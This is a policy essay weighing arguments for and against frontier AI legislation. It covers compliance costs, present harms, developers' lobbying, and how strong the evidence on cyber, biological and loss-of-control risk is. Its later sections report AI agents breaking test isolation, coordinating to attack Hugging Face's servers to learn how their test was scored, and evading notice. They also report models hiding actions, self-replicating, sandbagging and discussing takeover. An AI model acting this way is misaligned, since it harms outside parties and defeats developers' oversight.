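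The argument is more about the whole country's attractiveness and Americans' access to products than about any one state's position. It depends on *b* being large. If a single safety plan satisfies the strictest state, the other states' laws add little except filing, and the complaint becomes that one state's voters have set policy for everyone. The argument also supports having one law rather than none, so states should hold back on this ground only if Congress is likely to act. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 that they were obstructing a state while "mired in gridlock" themselves. Two years later, Congress was still gridlocked. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators had already left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package when Cantwell published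 her framework.

### Draghi's diagnosis of Europe

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, combined several of these arguments in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. His main concern was how attractive the EU was to technology companies. In the central passage, which Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, he counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He thought that complex procedures in fragmented national systems held young companies back, and that many EU laws took a precautionary approach, prescribing in advance how businesses should avoid harms that might never occur. In his view, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply, and young ones might choose not to operate in the EU.

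Europe's experience complicates the case for a single federal statute. The AI Act and the GDPR both apply across the EU, yet Draghi identified the unclear overlap between them as one of the problems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). A single legislature can still create a patchwork by passing overlapping laws or leaving enforcement to many authorities.

Draghi's diagnosis also covers far more than regulation. He asked for better connectivity, more computing infrastructure and a stronger electronics industry, and Fortune (2026) reports that electricity in Europe can cost two to three times as much as in the United States. If power prices keep data centres away, repealing a safety rule will not attract them. His report supports holding back on frontier rules only to the extent that those rules, rather than energy or the other hundred laws, explain why companies go elsewhere.

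### Writing immature methods into law

There is still no settled way to measure whether a frontier model is dangerous. If a statute names a test and researchers then find a better one, companies must pay to run both or stay with the worse one, while a rival abroad can switch at once. This argument is mainly about keeping a lead over rivals and, to a lesser extent, about attracting developers. The problem should also trouble people who care only about safety, because a company may spend its effort on an outdated test.

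After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, called the bill's requirements premature (*Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its own biological tests supports both positions, as does the way o1-mini undercut the computing threshold.

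Draghi's example is weaker. He criticised the AI Act for putting extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing threshold that some state-of-the-art models already exceeded. But legislators chose the threshold to catch the most capable models, so it works as intended when such models exceed it. It would be a poor threshold if it caught many harmless models or missed dangerous ones.

The argument's strength depends on whether the law prescribes a method and how quickly officials can change it. It is a serious objection to a licence that requires passing a fixed test, but has little force against SB 53, which lets each developer choose its methods. Immature methods are also a problem when a company decides alone whether to release a model, because it has to rely on the same imperfect tests.

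### What delay costs

Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He expected AI to benefit the economy, national security, healthcare and other fields. Delay means losing access to the economic and healthcare benefits, while in national security it threatens the lead over rivals.

Delaying AI could cause large losses in medicine. Suppose that AI-designed drugs would save 10,000 lives a year and that a rule postpones all of them by three months. The delay would cause about 2,500 deaths, a loss of $25 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the rule would have to cut the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people by 25 percentage points, or of one that kills a million by 0.25 percentage points. In Jones's model, longer lives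 can justify far more risk than extra income can, so medical gains are the strongest part of this argument.

The calculation assumes that delaying a model by three months delays the drug by three months. Trials and manufacturing take years, and where a shortage of trial patients or factories holds a drug back, a later model may delay it by much less. The calculation also assumes that the rule delays the model. A requirement to wait for official approval could do so, but a duty to publish a safety plan need not delay a release at all.

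In a speech quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, Vance said that the future of AI would depend on reliable power plants and chip factories, not on "hand-wringing about safety." If electricity and chips limit the pace of AI, a safety rule that affects neither will slow it less than his speech implies.

In defence, the argument assumes that early access helps the defender more than the attacker. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so a three-month delay does harm only if the hospital would have fixed the flaws before the criminal exploited them. Bengio (2024) rejected the supposed conflict between safety and progress, arguing that SB 1047 would also serve long-term innovation by encouraging research on AI safety. Even if that is true, long-term innovation would do little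 for a patient who needs a delayed drug this year.

### Losing influence over the technology

The last argument is that a country without leading AI companies will have to accept decisions made elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that federal policy could position the United States to lead the development of global standards. Supporters of Vance's speech extended the argument to political values. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda with Paris AI Action Summit Address* argues that if regulation ruins Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer along with Western market share. For the United States, the argument is about its lead over rivals, while a country such as Britain or France would first have to attract or build a leading developer.

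The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is good evidence for part of this claim. LawAI describes the American order behind it as an unprecedented use of export controls. Customers in Europe and Asia lost access to the models because of that order, and their own governments had no say in it.

But the United States had that influence because it was willing to use legal powers over a company on its territory. A government that attracts developers by promising never to direct them will have little control over what they do. The argument also assumes that the proposed rule would make the country lose its lead, which depends partly on whether rivals would slow down too. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told NPR that there was some reason to worry about overregulation, but that abandoning AI safety altogether could be an opportunity for China to show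 more leadership (Shivaram, 2025).

### Who makes these arguments

Several of the people and companies quoted here had money at stake. OpenAI would have had to comply with SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's position. Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with that firm's backing. Lovely points out in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that neither *Fortune* nor the politicians who relied on Li's essay mentioned this.

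Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was one of those politicians. After eight members of Congress had urged the governor to veto SB 1047, she called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune noted that her opposition was politically complicated because Wiener was interested in her seat and might have faced her daughter for it. Pelosi's opposition carried great political weight, but because she cited Li as an authority, it adds little independent evidence that Li was right.

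A company's self-interest doesn't make its claims about compliance costs false, and the company that would pay those costs often knows the most about them. Support for a rule can be self-interested too. Vance advised his audience to ask who would benefit when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation. If a company's support and opposition are both suspect, its motives are no guide to whether the rule is good. OpenAI has been on both sides, and by September 2026 its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

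A speaker's interest in the outcome matters more when they make a prediction without evidence, and most when they can help make it come true. When OpenAI warned that engineers would leave California, it was partly predicting its own decisions, so legislators had reason to ask for figures.

### What opponents offer in place of a statute

One alternative is to rely on existing law. Fraud, dangerous products and computer intrusion are already illegal in many circumstances, with or without AI. The Cato Institute welcomed a 2026 White House proposal as a light-touch approach that divided authority between Washington and the states, and contrasted it with an all-encompassing federal AI statute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, replied that the proposal would override state laws on frontier risk and replace them with "essentially nothing". LawAI notes that, in the case of the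 June order, officials alarmed about a model had no statute designed for the purpose, so they improvised a licensing system out of export controls. Developers may find that harder to plan for than a published rule.

Another alternative is voluntary testing. Kwon pointed to the safety commitments the White House obtained from leading developers, and OpenAI supported a bill to give the federal AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress. Companies can revise a voluntary test as soon as they find a better one, which avoids the problem of immature methods, but they can also abandon it. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, made the main objection at a Senate hearing in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing of Frontier AI Models* quotes him as saying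 that the scale of the danger was "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime".

Finally, the state could leave developers free to act and let victims sue them after harm occurs. This requires no approval or official test, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. The usual reply is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Opponents of regulation also disagree about how much liability they would accept. One of Li's main objections to SB 1047 was that it would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, and the White House, in its proposal, asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its rules to protect children. If the law does not hold developers responsible for misuse, the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to prevent a terrorist from using their model, which is one of the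 disasters that frontier laws are meant to avert.

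## Two other positions: regulate present harms first, or treat rules as an advantage

Some people reject the choice between preventing catastrophe and staying competitive. One group thinks catastrophe is the wrong basis for legislation, and that the law should instead deal with how people use AI and with harms they already suffer, such as fraud, discrimination and damage to mental health. Another thinks well-designed rules need not make a country less competitive and may even make it more so. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but was making this second argument by September 2026.

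### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known case against legislating for catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Narayanan still considers AI important. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he compared it to electricity and called existential threats a valid worry. But he expects AI's effects, good and bad, to take decades, because many steps separate a new ability from its use across the economy.

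They reason similarly about safety. An AI system has to do well in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, and a system that took its orders too literally would fail at the earlier stage. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

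The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 only partly fits this reasoning. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test, before any customer relied on them, as the argument predicts. But the test harmed an outside company, so keeping the agents out of important jobs was not enough to contain them.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build *resilience* (society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm) to *nonproliferation* (limits on who can build or obtain powerful models). In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions would delay access only briefly. They would put the effort into protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that testing before release could give defenders a useful head start.

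### Guesses about extinction

The break-even calculations in the case for binding rules need a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one has a usable one for extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate an asteroid's from physics and the record of smaller impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters can rely only on their own judgement.

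Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

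A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare catastrophes are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scored higher. Someone who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks as one-in-a-hundred could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

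The uncertainty matters more for rules that cost more. The superforecasters' median estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about one in 20,000 a year. At that level of risk, a $50 million rule still passes the break-even test very easily. A ban that cost $1 trillion a year would have to remove about a quarter of the risk to break even, or about 3 per cent if the median expert's estimate is used instead. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a disclosure law.

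*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replies that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it didn't exist. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on it.

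The two camps are closer in practice than in theory. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies". In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 53 does fairly well on these criteria because a legislature passed it and it mostly requires disclosure. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models does badly on all of them.

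### Attaching the law to uses

Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators are right to focus on how AI is used, a view close to the one Governor Newsom took when he vetoed SB 1047. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from someone trying to steal passwords, and a model can't distinguish them. The useful defences are therefore outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

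Rules on use also largely avoid the problem of one country bearing the costs of regulation while other countries share the protection. If a hospital adopts a bad diagnostic system, most of the patients it harms are in the country that failed to regulate it. A country that does regulate gets nearly all of the protection, so its government has good reason to act whatever other countries do. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about nuclear power. They argue that it never set off an arms race, as nuclear weapons did, because its accidents mainly hurt the country that built the plant.

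A law on how AI is used does little to prevent the disasters that frontier laws are aimed at. A terrorist planning a mass killing is already willing to break the law against murder, and is unlikely to obey a rule on how to use a chatbot. Such a law also would not have applied clearly to OpenAI's agents, because no customer was using them when they attacked Hugging Face. Screening DNA orders would help against the terrorist, and a legislature can require it in addition to regulating developers.

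### Present harms and the largest companies

People who want to regulate present harms first can point to victims whose cases would not count as catastrophic risks under SB 53. In 2024 fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by using a video call with faked colleagues. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

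Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, their argument against restricting developers does not extend to laws on harms that AI causes now. A legislature can also see whether such laws work. Officials can count frauds to check whether a rule has reduced them by 5 per cent, but nobody can observe whether a rule has lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent.

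The usual reply is that legislators already give present harms most of their attention. *AI as Normal Technology* counts 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024. The AI Futures Project calls the number misleading, since it probably includes any bill that mentions AI, but says the overwhelming majority dealt with matters such as bias, privacy and child pornography. That focus, along with existing law on fraud and discrimination, weakens the claim that frontier laws crowd out other protections, although a legislature with time for only one AI bill would still have to choose.

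A more political objection is that laws confined to catastrophe suit the largest companies. A developer can comply with SB 53, cite it as proof that the state regulates AI, and face no new duty to a bereaved family or a rejected job applicant. Such a law also does nothing about market power. Asad Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of cloud computing and can favour their own partners when they allocate it. He would use the remedies governments once applied to railways, such as rules against discriminating between customers.

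These complaints concern what a frontier law omits, and repealing SB 53 would not make the cloud market more competitive. Licensing and bans on open models threaten competition more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to leave fewer suppliers, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. The AI Futures Project answers that most proposed safety laws have protected open-source projects and that rules binding large corporations would help their smaller rivals. That describes SB 53 reasonably well, but it would not describe a law that made developers wait for a licence for every powerful model.

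### How a rule might help the companies it binds

The simplest argument for treating rules as an advantage is that they provide legal certainty. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of small drones, whose legal position in the United States was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration regulated them in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly, though drones were also getting cheaper and better, so the rule doesn't explain all of the growth. Similarly, a company may hesitate to buy an AI product when it doesn't know who would be liable for an error. A clear rule could persuade it to buy, even if the rule itself added some cost.

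Trust could work in a similar way. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that when buyers can't tell good products from bad, they won't pay enough for the good ones, and careful sellers may leave the market. An independent audit can let a careful developer prove its quality. But customers mainly pay for their own safety. A hospital will pay more for a model that gives its doctors sound advice, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Greater trust is therefore less likely to cover the cost of complying with catastrophic-risk rules than with rules on accuracy or privacy.

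A common standard can also make it worthwhile for companies to take precautions that none would take alone. Suppose two developers would each lose heavily if either had a serious accident, because the public would blame the whole industry. A safety programme costs the developer that runs it $100 million and lowers each developer's expected loss by $75 million. A developer that adopts the programme alone loses $25 million. If a rule makes both adopt it, each pays $100 million, avoids $150 million of expected losses and ends up $50 million better off. The gain shrinks if a third developer is outside the law's reach and takes their customers.

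### What happened under environmental rules

In a 1995 article, the business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules could prompt innovations that partly, or more than fully, offset the cost of compliance. This claim is known as the *Porter hypothesis*. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that must reduce it may discover a cheaper process. Sceptical economists asked why a profit-seeking company would need a law to make it look for savings.

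In 1997, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer made the idea easier to test by separating it into three versions. The *weak* version is that regulation prompts some innovation. The *narrow* version is that flexible rules prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a method. The *strong* version is that regulated companies end up more profitable or productive. In a 2011 study of about 4,000 facilities in seven industrial countries, Paul Lanoie and colleagues found strong support for the weak version, qualified support for the narrow one and none for the strong one. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato similarly concluded that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but that the benefits don't appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. They also found that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity was generally small.

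Environmental research therefore gives legislators some reason to expect frontier rules to produce better safety tools, but little reason to expect them to make developers richer. The comparison is loose, because cutting pollution can save raw materials and preventing a catastrophe does not. AI has one encouraging precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment techniques, which make models behave as their developers intend, with a large part in turning language models into commercial products. But companies adopted those techniques without a law requiring them, so although the example shows that safety research can be profitable, it doesn't show that regulation is needed to bring it about.

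### The developers change their stance

The developers' own conduct is a more direct test. On 12 August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. It feared that California would otherwise hold back AI as its environmental review law had held back housebuilding. Four weeks later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It said it would have preferred federal rules, but that the bill would write into law practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would reduce the temptation to cut back on disclosure to compete.

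OpenAI's position changed in stages. In June 2026 its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal framework based on the states' frontier laws. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that the company wanted mandatory federal evaluation before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a model could be deployed. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before Congress adjourned in December. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of DNA orders. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that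 OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills.

Lehane argued largely from the second position. He wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments did not trust AI enough to adopt it, and that safeguards were "not a concession against innovation". OpenAI may have recognised a shared risk. Its own agents had just broken into another company's servers, and each developer in the two-developer example above would sincerely want a law binding both, even though it would not follow the same rules alone. Critics close to the White House, according to NDTV, say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and a single federal law might reassure investors.

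A company can have both motives, so the useful evidence is what it does when they conflict. If it is worried about shared risk, it should accept duties that add to its existing burdens. Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence because the company already did what SB 53 required. OpenAI's support for the four California bills is also weak evidence, because they had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day. OpenAI also called for prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model has breached. This is stronger evidence, since the requirement would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. However, The Business Times reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that its agents had hijacked a German website, and had kept quiet about it.

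Any barriers to entry should be visible in the thresholds that determine which companies have duties. Lehane wanted the duties to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to spare start-ups and most open models, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the sceptical reading. But he also wanted the duties to depend on capability, so a small company that reached the frontier cheaply might have the same ones as OpenAI. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt such a company from the main duties. The sceptics would have a much better case if OpenAI lobbied to remove revenue thresholds as such rivals appeared.

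A company's position on pre-emption is probably the most informative test of its motives. A company that wants everyone to be careful can accept a federal minimum that states may exceed, while one that mainly wants to escape stricter laws needs the federal rule to be a maximum. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane called his approach "reverse federalism", with states converging on rules that Congress could later adopt. In September he said that states should keep legislating until Congress acted, and that harmonisation did not mean freezing the requirements. He did not say whether states could set stricter rules after Congress acted. The bills each company supports, including the federal bill Anthropic has drafted, and political spending will be more reliable evidence than the companies' essays. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,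 has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour stricter state AI laws.

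## Is the evidence of catastrophic risk strong enough to legislate on?

The developers' motives would matter less if legislators could check the danger for themselves, and by December 2026 they could check some of it. Tests and real incidents had shown that the most capable AI agents sometimes attack computers nobody told them to attack, and that their developers can fail to notice. But no known incident had come near fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage, the figures in SB 53, and the claim that such behavior could lead to a disaster of that size still rested on argument. The evidence is fairly clearly strong enough to justify disclosure and incident reporting, but far too weak to justify a ban.

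### Mostly forecasts in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, in the journal *Science*, 25 academics, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments to require rigorous risk assessments and to make developers demonstrate that their systems could not cause harm. They thought AI might outperform people in many critical fields in the current decade or the next, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). These were experts' forecasts about systems that did not exist yet.

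In the largest survey of AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a median chance of about 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Only around 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and rewording the question could double the median.

Laboratory tests were less alarming. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams using a chatbot to plan a hypothetical biological attack produced plans no more workable than those of teams using only the internet. That same month, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 100 biologists and students and found small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant. Even MIRI (2024), a research institute whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field, told a US government consultation that the systems of the time were probably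 not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Newsom therefore had little evidence of catastrophic risk beyond expert judgement about future models when he vetoed SB 1047.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence has changed most for cyberattacks, partly because researchers can test hacking ability safely and score it automatically. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was doubling every eight months, that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The first rate multiplies the length by nearly three each year, and the second by more than five.

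The AI Security Institute (AISI) also built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. On a fixed computing budget, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed nearly ten. In April, with a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI called this a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so we can't infer from the result how the same model would do against a well-run bank.

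Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims getting better at recognising when attackers use AI, and the count includes both trivial and serious attacks. One of the serious attacks forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that officials inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature while investigations continued. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* notes that nobody had established who carried it out.

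A cyberattack can clearly cause catastrophic financial damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, and its Russian developers had no modern AI. It is still uncertain how many more people could now launch a similar attack with AI's help, and how much AI will help defenders.

### Biology

The best evidence on biological weapons is a randomised trial that researchers ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks that together resembled constructing a virus. Half could use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's primary outcome, compared with five of the 76 without.

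This reassuring result rules out less than it seems to. So few people succeeded in either group that the chatbot users would have needed about 13 or 14 successes, nearly three times as many as the others, for the difference to be statistically significant. The chatbot users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a gap that narrowly missed significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

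The trial makes it hard to claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a bioweapons maker. It doesn't settle the question for late 2026, because developers have since released several generations of stronger models. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would make fewer elementary mistakes and might need help with different things.

### Agents that escaped a test

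Until 2026, evidence about loss of control came mainly from tests of the abilities a model would need to evade its developer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the success rate on its self-replication tests, in which a model must carry out the steps of copying itself elsewhere, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models could also deliberately do badly in a test when a researcher told them to. Both results concern what models can do on request.

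In August 2026, Eastern Eye reported that models under test at AISI had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being instructed to. Tests can provoke behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, so these results are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how common it is.

In July 2026 this behaviour occurred outside the laboratory, in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents coordinated for five days, and OpenAI learned of the intrusion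 only after Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post.

The failure to notice may be the most important part of this account for a legislator. Developers have long warned that their models might behave badly, but have usually added that they would catch it. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), addressed to President Trump, called the attack as clear a warning shot as anyone could have asked for.

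### The letter of 29 November 2026

Four months later AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about recursive self-improvement, the prospect that AI systems will build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham responded by making AI control the priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

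Their reasoning starts with how AI companies now work. In August 2026 Claude models led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor, METR estimates that the models are now improving about twice as fast as before. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss could carry over into the next model.

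There is no known way to guarantee that a model always acts as its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. De Zoete and Burnikell found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, a view they held while remaining "highly uncertain".

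It is very uncertain when AI progress will speed up, or by how much. Inc. Russia reports that a shortage of computing power or training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of the figures came from developers' internal estimates. Six days of work by an agent can also produce less than six days of progress.

The letter's central sentence is about what could happen on the current course, so the letter is not a prediction of catastrophe. The directors did not report that any company had completely automated its research, and Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is also different from evidence that they will fail. As a next step, the directors proposed draft voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management, which are much milder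 than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, was more cautious about loss of control. More than 100 experts wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair and the backing of over 30 countries. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though those abilities were improving. They also noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. They used the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that rules can come too early or too late.

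The two documents are compatible. The report reviewed published research, which is usually months old, and had to satisfy a large panel. The letter came after the Hugging Face attack and drew on AISI's own tests and on data that companies had shared with AISI, so it is more up to date, but outsiders can check less of it. The letter also went further than officials had a year earlier. In October 2025 the head of MI5, quoted by the House of Lords Library, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI and stressed that he was choosing his words carefully.

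### From an incident to a catastrophe

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, draws the most alarming conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The agents found one another, broke their rules together and gained control of the computers running their evaluation, but they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Christiano thinks current training could teach models to do both, because it rewards high scores, and models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%.

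A more cautious reader would reply that the two missing things distinguish a takeover from an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test. The agents had a narrow aim, their victim detected them, and nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI had also chosen to test hacking skills with inadequate barriers, which better engineering could fix. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who believes his company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, still rates the risk from current models as low.

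Both sides can agree that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is roughly the number of serious incidents in a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them escalates. Suppose there are three incidents a year and one in 1,000 would escalate into a disaster with 10,000 deaths. The yearly risk is then 0.3 per cent. A rule costing $50 million would have to cut that risk by 0.05 percentage points, or a sixth, to break even. If only one in 10,000 incidents would escalate, the yearly risk is 0.03 per cent, and even a rule that eliminated it would cost more than it saved.

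The events of 2026 provide some evidence of how often incidents occur, but very little about the chance that one escalates into a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty, but they can examine a fault at a reactor, list the other safety systems that would have had to fail, and estimate how close the plant came to an accident. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. The chance of escalation probably also changes with each generation of models, which makes past incidents an imperfect guide to future ones.

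The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *t* years, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below 3/*t* a year. Less than four years passed between the release of GPT-4 and December 2026, so the record over that period rules out only catastrophes more frequent than about one every fifteen months. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent would take 300 years without a catastrophe, even if the models stopped changing.

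Christiano's interpretation has more support than it did in 2024, because AI agents have now coordinated against their developer's rules without being asked to. But his estimate of roughly even odds depends on how future systems will behave, which no incident has tested.

### How much evidence each duty needs

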